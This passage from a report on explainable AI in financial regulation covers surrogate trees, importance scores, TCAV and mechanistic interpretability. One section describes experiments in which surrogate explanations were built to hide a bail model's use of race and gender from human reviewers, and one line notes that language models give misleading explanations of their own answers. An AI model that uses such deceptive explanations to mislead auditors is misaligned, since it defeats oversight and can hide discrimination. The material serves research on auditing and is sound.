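If the supervisor will accept an account of the whole model that is right for most applicants, the bank can fit a small decision tree to the network's outputs and report the tree's fidelity. Rudin objects to such surrogates, but her objection does not matter to a supervisor who asked only for an approximation.

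The supervisor may instead require an exact account, whether or not a person can follow it. The bank can then hand over the code and the weights, which according to Chung and colleagues are the only true description of a deep network's complete mechanism. The supervisor's staff could run the network on any cases they chose. How much of an account a reader has to follow also depends on what the reader is looking for. Fresz and colleagues point out that an expert looking for defects need not understand an entire explanation and can search for the parts where a defect seems likely.

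Finally, somebody may discover that the network is equivalent to a short rule, as the fraud network is to "check every order with exactly one foreign address". The bank can then supply the rule. A bank that cannot comply this year might therefore be able to comply next year with the same network, if researchers have worked out what it does by then. The argument against networks holds if the bank has no such rule when the supervisor asks, even if nobody has proved that none exists.

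### The example of algorithmic trading

Bibal and colleagues give only one example of a whole-model requirement, Article 17(2) of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments. The article applies to investment firms whose computers decide such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order. A national supervisor can require such a firm to provide a description of the nature of its trading strategies, details of the parameters or limits that bind the system, the key compliance and risk controls, and details of the tests. The supervisor may also "at any time, request further information" about the firm's algorithmic trading and the systems it uses.

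A trading firm might use a network to predict the price of a share one second ahead. The firm can describe its strategy of offering to buy slightly below the predicted price and to sell slightly above it. It can also state the largest order the system may send, describe the control that blocks anything larger, and produce its test results. None of this requires knowing how the network arrives at a prediction.

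The whole-model reading has to rely on the supervisor's power to request further information. That power is broad enough for a persistent supervisor to ask why the network predicts what it does, but the article doesn't specify how well the answers must enable the supervisor to understand it. A firm that handed over its weights would be providing information about its systems, even if nobody at the supervisor could understand the weights. If the supervisor asked whether the system might ever send an absurdly large order, the firm could point to the block, which works whatever the network predicts.

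The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets out detailed rules under Article 17, gives better support for the strict reading. Its preamble says that a firm's regular self-assessment should give it "a full understanding" of its trading systems and algorithms, including any it has bought from others. Taken literally, that would exclude a large network. The binding articles are milder. Compliance staff need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate, and must stay in contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. For bought-in software, the firm needs enough knowledge and documentation to meet its obligations. The articles also cover the algorithm's behaviour as a whole, but the firm meets that requirement by testing, using methods that must ensure the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner and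 keeps working in stressed markets.

Supervisors have since had to apply these rules to machine learning. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which promotes consistent supervision across the EU, published a non-binding briefing on 26 February 2026. ESMA (2026) acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor the detailed rules specifically address AI. It infers that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It bases this on the duty to give compliance staff a general understanding. This reading goes beyond the text of Article 17(2) but requires much less than complete knowledge of the model.

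Other parts of the briefing fit poorly with a ban on networks. ESMA defines a trading strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and results in observable, testable trading behaviour, so a firm can describe its strategy without describing every weight. ESMA also notes that some market participants already use neural networks and other advanced techniques to generate trading signals, often with no human intervention before the order is sent. It tells firms to account for the resulting risks when they design the controls that check orders before they reach the market, which would make little sense if Article 17(2) already prohibited such models.

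The Dutch markets supervisor, the AFM, has taken much the same approach. In 2022 it investigated a sample of high-frequency trading firms. Its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, says that several of them used machine learning on a large scale, mainly to predict prices. The report names lack of explainability as one of two main risks and warns that the inner workings of such models can be beyond human understanding. When the AFM announced the findings, it said it expected firms to be able to explain their decisions to send orders to the market.

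In April 2026, the AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* adopted ESMA's recommendations and called for trading algorithms that are "explainable, auditable" and do not act unintentionally. The AFM planned to ask some firms and banks for their yearly validation reports in the third quarter. Neither the AFM nor ESMA has said how much explanation is enough, so a stricter practice remains possible. For now, both treat an opaque model as a risk for the firm to control. Article 17(2) concerns the firm's systems as a whole, but it does not meet the conditions under which a network must fail, because it does not demand an account that is correct on every input and that a person can follow.

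### Reasons that make sense to a person

Bibal and colleagues end with a concession that weakens the legal side of the argument. They say that machine learning researchers want to understand the mathematical model that produces the decisions, while lawyers want "a train of thought" that makes a particular decision meaningful to the person reading it, even if it does not explain the mathematics. The lawyers' idea, they write, "seems to be the explainability requirement wanted in law". They mainly have in mind courts and public authorities, which must state the legal grounds for their decisions. But if the distinction holds more widely, few laws will ever impose a duty at their fourth level.

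Their example also shows what such a law would give up. In a 2018 study by Hai Ye and colleagues, a neural network took the facts of a criminal case and the charges, and wrote a passage like those in which courts give their reasons. If another model had decided on the charges, the passage could make that decision meaningful to a defendant. But the network receives only the facts and the charges, so it would write the same justification whether the other model had based the charges on the evidence or on the defendant's postcode.

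## The view that approximate explanations of the whole network are enough

A large network fails a whole-model requirement only if the explanation has to be right for every input. A supervisor might accept an approximate explanation, as travellers accept a simplified map. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which shows the tunnels as simple lines and so distorts where they run. Passengers who want to know where to change trains are better off with this map than with an accurate plan of the tunnels.

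Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, give practical reasons for approximating a whole network with a small interpretable model, or surrogate. A firm that replaces its network with an interpretable model often loses accuracy, they argue, and a firm that relies on local explanations has to check every prediction separately. With a surrogate, a data scientist can look for faults in the small model while the firm keeps using the network. This works only if the surrogate resembles the network closely enough, and researchers have tried several ways to achieve that.

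### Trees that imitate a network

In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published an algorithm called TREPAN, which builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. It never looks inside the network. It only asks the network to classify inputs, including invented ones, and proceeds as follows:

1. The network classifies all the training cases, and the tree starts as a single end point, or leaf, that contains them all.
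2. TREPAN picks the leaf where another question could improve the tree most. It multiplies the share of cases that reach each leaf by the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree, and takes the leaf with the highest result.
3. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach that leaf, TREPAN invents more that fit all the earlier answers on the path, and the network classifies them too.
4. TREPAN searches for the question that best separates the network's classes. The question may take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
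5. A leaf becomes final once nearly all its cases belong to one class. In the experiments, the whole tree stopped growing at 15 questions.

The third step deals with a weakness of ordinary tree learning, in which so few cases reach the lower questions that the algorithm chooses them badly. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and measured its fidelity on unseen cases:

| Task | Inputs | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree (average) |
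|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On all four tasks, these trees were more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the standard tree was only 71.0 per cent accurate. The network had evidently found patterns that the standard algorithm missed, and TREPAN put some of them into a readable form. The tree for promoters, which are stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, matched the true answer more often than it matched the network's answer, although it was meant to describe the network.

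Bastani and colleagues refined the idea two decades later. Their algorithm first estimates how the inputs are distributed, then draws as many new cases as each question requires. They scored fidelity with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed positives against false alarms. For networks trained on three medical data sets, their trees scored 0.956 for breast cancer, 0.997 for skin disease and 0.842 for prostate cancer. A standard tree algorithm scored lower on all three.

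They also tested whether people could understand the result, which Craven and Shavlik had estimated only by counting questions and symbols. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a 31-node tree that imitated a random forest for diabetes risk. When asked which parts of the explanation applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91 per cent answered correctly, compared with 65 per cent on the matching question about a shorter list of if-then rules.

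The diabetes tree led to a discovery. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classed those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that in the past year these patients had at least seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. Patients who had not seen a doctor were more likely to be in danger without knowing it. A hospital that used the forest to allocate preventive care would therefore have withdrawn it from people who needed it. A ranking of inputs by overall influence would not have revealed this, because none of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential inputs.

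The trees are less stable than such a discovery suggests. When Bastani and colleagues ran their algorithm ten times on the same forest, with 2,000 new cases per question, on average 52 per cent of the corresponding nodes in two trees were identical. With 20,000 cases, the figure rose to 67 per cent. They prove that as the number of cases grows, the tree converges on the one their step-by-step method would build with unlimited data, but that tree may still differ from the black box.

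The fraud network from earlier in the report shows how large that difference can be. It outputs 1, for a check, when exactly one of the two addresses is foreign, and 0 otherwise. A tree with four leaves describes it exactly. But if the four kinds of order are equally common, a first split on either address achieves nothing on its own, since half the orders on each side still need a check. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues stops when no split brings an immediate gain, so with unlimited data it would never make the first split. With a finite sample, small chance imbalances would probably get it started. TREPAN can avoid this problem by splitting on whether at least one address is foreign, which separates out the purely domestic orders.

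Trees approximate networks less well on images. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a tree in which each question takes a weighted sum of all the pixels and gives a probability of going right or left. They trained it on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. On handwritten digits, the network was 99.21 per cent accurate, this tree 96.76 per cent, and a tree trained on the true labels alone 94.45 per cent. On a data set of printed capital letters, a group of networks was 95.9 per cent accurate and the tree trained with their predictions 81.0 per cent.

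Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the difference in accuracy between a network and its tree sets a minimum on how often they disagree. That minimum is 2.45 per cent of images for the digits and 14.9 per cent, about one in seven, for the letters. The digit tree is also hard to read. It is eight questions deep and each question has 784 weights, so one path from top to bottom contains 6,272 weights. Viewing each question's weights as a picture helps. In a smaller tree, one such picture shows the two areas of ink that would turn a 3 into an 8.

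Frosst and Hinton meant people to use the tree in place of the network. The tree therefore doesn't have to match the network faithfully, but it is less accurate than the network.

These experiments are weak evidence about today's largest networks. TREPAN's networks had at most 40 hidden units, and the data sets on which Bastani and colleagues imitated networks had between 97 and 569 cases. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) makes progress on speed with an algorithm that turns certain networks into trees in polynomial time, so the computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. The algorithm uses the network's internal structure, which TREPAN ignores. But a faster algorithm does not make the resulting tree any smaller, and one with a million leaves would still be too large for a person to understand.

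### Plots and scores for single inputs

Other methods summarise what each input does instead of imitating the network. The oldest in common use is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To plot the effect of income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to the same value, leaves everything else as it is, and averages the network's outputs. Repeating this for other incomes gives a curve.

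For the fraud network the curve is flat. Half of the orders need a check whether the analyst makes every billing address domestic or every one foreign, so the average is 0.5 both times. The increases and decreases cancel out, which Carrillo and colleagues list as a known problem of the method. They also point out that the method works badly when inputs are correlated, because it averages over cases that hardly ever occur. A plot for age, for instance, might include 20-year-olds with 30 years in the same job.

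The average can mislead even when no effects cancel. Suppose half the applicants to the two-unit loan network earn €25,000 and half earn €75,000. Going from one to three years in the job raises the score by 1 for the better paid and by nothing for the others. The plot shows the average rise of 0.5, but no applicant's score rises by that amount.

One remedy is an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each case instead of an average. For the fraud network, it shows two lines going up and two going down, so the reader at least sees that the billing address matters and that something else determines the direction of its effect. Accumulated local effects plots, designed for correlated inputs, average the changes in output rather than the outputs. They don't help here, because the changes are +1 and −1, which average to zero. A partial dependence plot of both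 addresses together is exact, but in a model with many inputs the analyst has to know which pair to plot.

A linear surrogate fails on this network too. The linear formula with the smallest squared error on the four outputs is the constant 0.5, which gives both addresses a weight of zero and explains none of the variation. If the surrogate only has to answer yes or no, a linear rule can do no better than "check every order with a foreign address", which agrees with the network on three of the four kinds of order. Its fidelity is 75 per cent, but it checks orders where both addresses are foreign, which the network is meant to let through.

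Permutation importance, the shuffling method described in the previous section, does detect that both addresses matter. It doesn't show the direction of their effect because there isn't one. A related method, LOCO (leave one covariate out), compares a model's error with and without a given input. It produces the same result for the fraud network, because one address alone predicts fraud no better than guessing.

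Both methods score an input by what happens when only that input is missing. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2020, also measures what an input adds when others are missing. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly. In effect, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible sequence, and credits each input with its average improvement to the prediction. In the fraud network, someone who guesses 0.5 for every order has an average squared error of 0.25. Learning one address doesn't improve the guess, and learning the second reduces the error to zero. Each address comes second in half of the sequences, so each gets a score of 0.125.

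The scores are fair and correctly computed, but a network that did the exact opposite, checking orders whose two addresses match, would have the same scores. A supervisor can therefore use these methods to find out whether a model relies on an input, but not what the model does with it.

### Groups of cases and human concepts

A single list of important inputs for all cases can hide the fact that different inputs matter for different people. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, try to avoid this with a method called Global Attribution Mapping. It starts with local attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one prediction. The method removes the plus and minus signs, rescales each list of scores to add up to 1, and measures how similar the lists are, giving more weight to disagreements about important inputs. It then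 groups cases with similar lists and reports each group's size and most typical list.

In a test on artificial data, only input A mattered for half of the cases and only input B for the other half. The method found groups of 953 and 1,047 cases and gave the right input more than 90 per cent of the weight in each. When A mattered for 75 per cent of the cases, the method put 72 per cent of them in the first group. The method has no fidelity figure because it produces rankings, which cannot predict what the network will do.

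The result depended heavily on which technique produced the local scores. The good figures came from LIME. With integrated gradients, the two groups should have been equal in size but had 610 and 1,390 members. Integrated gradients compares each case with a neutral reference case, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no natural choice of reference for these data.

They also tested the method with people, using data on applications for home equity credit. Most of 55 online workers could use the charts to identify three inputs that were pure noise, and 94 per cent of the responses were right. But when 55 credit modellers compared the method with an older one that selects a varied set of local explanations, they split almost evenly between preferring the newer method, preferring the older one and having no preference.

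Dropping the signs loses information. In the fraud network, if the local scores are Shapley values, each address lowers the output by 0.25 when the network lets an order through and raises it by 0.25 when the network requires a check. Without the signs, all four orders have the same scores, so the method would report a single group in which each address has half the importance, with no difference between checked and unchecked orders.

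Scores for inputs are of little use for photographs, where the inputs are pixels. Been Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors, 2018) to measure the influence of concepts that people recognise. To test whether stripes influence how a network recognises zebras, an analyst runs pictures of stripes and random pictures through the network and records the outputs of one hidden layer. A linear classifier then finds the direction within that layer that leads from the random pictures towards the stripes. For each zebra photograph, the analyst calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which it would. Repeating the test with other random pictures guards against chance results.

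Lay readers can easily understand a high TCAV score, which is rare among these methods. But the analyst can only test concepts someone has thought of. If the network also relies on the grass in the background, no test for stripes will show it. Like Global Attribution Mapping, TCAV makes no predictions about the network's outputs, so nobody can state its fidelity as a percentage. Fresz and colleagues recommend combining several explanation methods, but they add that there is no established way to proceed if the methods disagree.

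### What a fidelity figure leaves out

Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of approximate explanations, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a surrogate which agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Someone who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot rely on any of them, and so has no reason to trust the black box either.

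For a decision already made, a bank can partly answer this objection by running both the network and the surrogate on the applicant's data and checking whether they agree. The objection is much stronger against general conclusions. If a supervisor concludes from the surrogate that the bank treats young and old applicants alike, there is no single case to check, and the 10 per cent of cases where the surrogate and the network disagree may include the ones that would show the opposite. Among 1,000 applicants, for example, a surrogate can match the network for all 900 members of the majority and none of the 100 members of a minority, and still have 90 per cent fidelity.

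A fidelity percentage also means little without a comparison. If a bank's network refuses nine applicants in ten, a surrogate that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 90 per cent but contains no information about how the network distinguishes between applicants.

A surrogate can also match a model's decisions but be wrong about what would change them. Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) therefore propose a stricter measure in *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*. In their example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 27-year-old with a salary of 50,000 and debts of 30,000. It would still refuse if the debts were 20,000, but would accept if the salary were 70,000. A surrogate passes for this applicant only if it makes the same decision as the bank's model in all three cases.

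The 75 per cent rule for the fraud network, "check every order with a foreign address", does badly on this kind of test. Each of the eight ways to change one address on one of the four kinds of order reverses the network's decision, but the rule predicts only four of these reversals. A customer who used the rule to learn which changes would have avoided a check would be misinformed about half of them.

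Rudin considers it a more important problem that two models can give nearly identical outputs for different reasons, so even a surrogate that almost always agrees with the black box may use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model that fits a curved effect of age badly can reduce its error by using any input correlated with age, including race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

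*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate estimated from a limited number of observations. On this account, if the set of questions put to the network is too narrow to tell rival surrogates apart, several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The trees of Bastani and colleagues illustrate the risk, since they shared only about half to two thirds of their nodes from one run to the next.

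### Summaries that hid race and gender

If a surrogate can falsely suggest that a model uses race, it can also hide a model's use of race. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to build surrogates that hide this. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. First they asked 47 law students which of 37 inputs a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students unanimously rejected race and gender. The inputs they most wanted were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

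Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring both of the approved inputs. It predicted the outcomes of unseen cases with 83 per cent accuracy. Next they fitted three surrogates to it and controlled which inputs each one could mention. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

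| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance, and the differences in fidelity are too small to explain it. Most students trusted the model if the description they saw left out race and gender, even though they had been warned that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

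The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other inputs carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone over 60 and approves everyone else, and in the lender's data everyone over 60 is retired and nobody younger is. The surrogate "refuse retired people" agrees with the model on every applicant in the data and never mentions age. The two would disagree about a 62-year-old who still works, but the data includes no such applicant.

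An auditor allowed to run the model on invented applicants can create that person and find out which input the model uses. TREPAN would do this automatically, because it invents cases by drawing each input separately, which breaks the link between age and retirement. Partial dependence plots also break such links. This is a flaw when an analyst wants to know how the model treats real applicants, but an advantage when the question is which input the model uses. Fidelity figures usually come from real cases, where the link is intact, so they cannot reveal the deception.

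The experiment has two limits. The "black box" was a set of readable rules, because the students had to be able to judge it, and the researchers designed the surrogates to deceive. The experiment therefore shows what a dishonest firm could do, but not how often an honest surrogate misleads. In a small, more encouraging follow-up, six other participants could query the explanation software themselves, for example about defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model.

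Later work suggests that explanations can fail to expose discrimination even when nobody intends to deceive. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed people profiles of loan applicants and a model's prediction of whether each would repay on time. They had deliberately trained the model to be biased against women. One version used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which disadvantaged graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

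The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was a listed feature, but not when the model used university as a proxy for gender. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted more of the biased predictions. Information about the model as a whole helped when the bias was hidden. Participants who learned that the model favoured men and that certain universities were closely associated with women recognised the unfairness and gave the women more favourable predictions. The charts were local explanations, and every one of them could have been accurate. But participants also needed to know who attends which university, a fact about the world that no description of the model's workings contains.

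Misleading explanations can concern traits other than race and gender. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examined the reasons language models give for single answers, and judged them by whether they help predict how the model will answer an altered question. When the models predicted people's income, seriously misleading explanations were no more common than usual where race, sex or age was at issue, but 1.6 times as common as usual where level of education was. However, a firm that selects its own surrogate may be trying to win an auditor's approval, which these models were not.

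### When a simplification is harmless

Rudin's objection seems too broad, because it would also count against the many scientific models that are deliberately inaccurate. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to what he calls the rationalization objection, that a surrogate can only offer a rationalisation because it works quite differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He replies that idealised scientific models also differ from their targets in these ways, yet scientists gain real understanding from them. If an explanation model is an idealisation of the network, it does not need to match the network's outputs perfectly or compute its answers in a similar way.

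This shows that a surrogate can be false and still be useful, but not that any particular surrogate is useful. Sullivan asks what separates good distortions from bad ones. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not affect each other. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the effect hardly changes the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms to the law and finding that the terms are close to zero under those conditions. At high pressure the effect is too large to ignore, so they use another law.

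Sullivan's contrasting case is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread no further than five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much longer distances. People used the model to decide who was to blame for the pollution, and the simplification shifted blame from motorists to farmers. The institute later removed it. Sullivan adopts a view of idealisation on which a good simplification distorts only things that make no difference to what it is supposed to explain. She finds that the leading methods for scoring inputs often fail this test, as do counterfactual explanations.

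Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on who is using it. A decision tree that ignores how a credit network combines postcode and age may serve a banker who wants to forecast how many loans the bank will grant. It is useless to a supervisor looking for discrimination against older people in poor districts, because it leaves out the combination that would reveal it.

Someone also has to know how large the error is and where it lies. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a reply to Rudin, argues that the value of simplified explanations depends on users knowing where they depart from the model, and on someone having validated them and set bounds on the error. Measuring the overall error is easy, since anyone with access to the network can compare its answers with the surrogate's. But even if the two agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, they may still disagree on up to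 about 0.3 per cent of cases overall, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or about 3,000 people for a bank with a million applicants. The supervisor would also need separate figures for each group that matters, and some groups will be small.

Firms and researchers have often not established how reliable their approximations are. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) criticised the field for offering approximations as explanations without testing them properly or stating where they hold. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) found that most surrogates in use still lacked rigorous assurances. Readers can't tell whether an untested surrogate is a good idealisation.

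The case for approximation is strongest when people use the surrogate to find possible faults and then check for them in the model itself. Bastani and colleagues checked their tree's rule about nail infections against the forest and the patient records and found the same pattern in both, so it did not matter whether the tree was wrong about other patients. A supervisor can use a surrogate in this way whatever its fidelity, provided that the network is available for checking. Finding one fault this way does not assure the supervisor that there are no others. The tree contained one strange rule about people who had seen a doctor, and the forest may have contained others that affected too few patients to appear among the tree's 31 nodes.

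## The view that a network can be read from its internal parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's weights compute, rather than imitating the network from the outside as a surrogate does. They treat a trained network as a program that a learning algorithm produced in a form people find hard to read. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared the task to reverse engineering software, where a programmer reconstructs readable source code from machine instructions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) uses this comparison to describe the field's original motives.

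On this view, large networks are black boxes only because nobody has decompiled them yet. The legal argument against networks assumes that nobody knows a simpler model with the same outputs, but a successful decompilation would produce one. The fraud network described earlier is a small example. Anyone who reads its three lines of arithmetic can derive the rule "check every order with exactly one foreign address" and see why the network follows it.

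### More internal features than neurons

Researchers call hidden units neurons. For years, most neurons in large networks seemed impossible to describe so neatly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image network, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

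A leading explanation for such mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more internal features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons must record three internal features: "citation", "dialogue" and "Korean". The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer checks for a feature by measuring how far the two neurons' combined output points in that feature's direction. If only "citation" is present, the measurement is 1 for "citation" and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero. The same works for the other two features, so two neurons can record three features without error when only one is present at a time.

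The arrangement fails when the internal features occur together. With two present, each measures only 0.5, and with all three present, they cancel out to zero. Superposition therefore suits internal features that are rarely active at the same time, like most topics in a large body of text. As a result, anyone trying to read the network finds that a neuron takes part in several internal features and that each feature is spread across several neurons.

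Bricken and colleagues tried to recover the hidden directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer in terms of a longer list of parts. The method works as follows:

1. The analyst runs the language model on a large amount of text and records the outputs of one layer. Bricken and colleagues recorded the 512 neurons of their model's only such layer 8 billion times.
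2. The analyst trains the autoencoder to reproduce each set of 512 numbers after passing it through a wider layer of its own, which in this study had between 512 and 131,072 units.
3. During training, a penalty on the wider layer's activity pushes most of its units to zero, so that each set of 512 numbers has to be rebuilt from a few active units.
4. The analyst reads the passages that activate each unit, gives it a label such as "Korean text", and tests the label by changing the unit's value and watching what happens to the model's predictions.

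The autoencoder approximates the layer's output x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Unlike the TCAV method, which can only test for concepts the analyst thought of in advance, an autoencoder can find internal features nobody was looking for.

A list of internal features doesn't show how the network combines them. To explain a calculation, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts inside the network that together carry out an identifiable step. The three lines of the fraud network form one small circuit. In a larger network, researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off or replacing parts. If the circuit is right, the behaviour should disappear when they remove the circuit and remain when they remove everything else.

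### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came close to decompiling a whole network in this way. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps around to zero at 113, so the correct answer for 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37.

The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers use attention, a mechanism that decides how much information to take from each position in the input. This one has a single layer, with four attention units followed by 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those pairs and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly too. By then it had learned the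 following method:

1. It places both numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of the circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine. A full turn leads back to the same point, so subtracting 113 requires no extra step.
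3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.
4. It does this on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

The sum 100 + 50 shows why one circle is not enough. With k = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but a wrong answer, 45, scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores only about 1.4.

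Nanda and colleagues first noticed the method because the network's weights and activity rose and fell in regular waves. They then tested their account by changing the network to match it. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single value of k explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing all 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five waves from the output raised the loss greatly, while removing everything else, which had been adding a little noise, lowered it by 70 per cent.

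This is about as good as such explanations get, but it still has gaps. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and the sum of five cosines explains only 95 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

An auditor who only wanted to know whether the network adds correctly would not need to understand its method, because the task was known in advance and a computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments. Knowing the method becomes valuable when nobody can run every combination of inputs, as with a credit network that takes 1,000 inputs. But the analyst would then also have no list of right answers to check the explanation against.

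### Other networks, other methods

An explanation of one network may not hold for another that does the same job. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same addition task, with 59 in place of 113. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention to be equal across all positions, the network learned a different method, the Pizza.

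The Pizza method can be pictured on a clock face. To add two numbers, it takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4, which have the same total. The sum 9 + 9 also comes to 6 on a clock, and its midpoint is at 9 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Each total has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint.

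This method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock, because all such pairs have the same midpoint. The centre is the midpoint of 1 and 7, for example, and also of 2 and 8. The network compensates by using several circles that fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

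Most of the networks used neither method in a clean form. Of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly, only 34 per cent passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. For those with two, three or four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyse later. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since argued that the different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, analysts may be able to reuse the general idea across networks, but they would still have to work out the details for each one.

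Each time a firm retrains its model, the new network may make almost the same decisions as the old one by a different method. The firm therefore has to check that the old explanation still applies before giving it to its supervisor.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Ablation tests don't settle how good an explanation has to be. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes the stricter standard of using the explanation to prove something about the network. A better explanation allows a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee.

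Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average. The researchers found a simple mechanism inside them. Attention goes mostly to large numbers, with each number receiving about 3.4 times as much as the number one below it, and the network then copies the number that receives the most.

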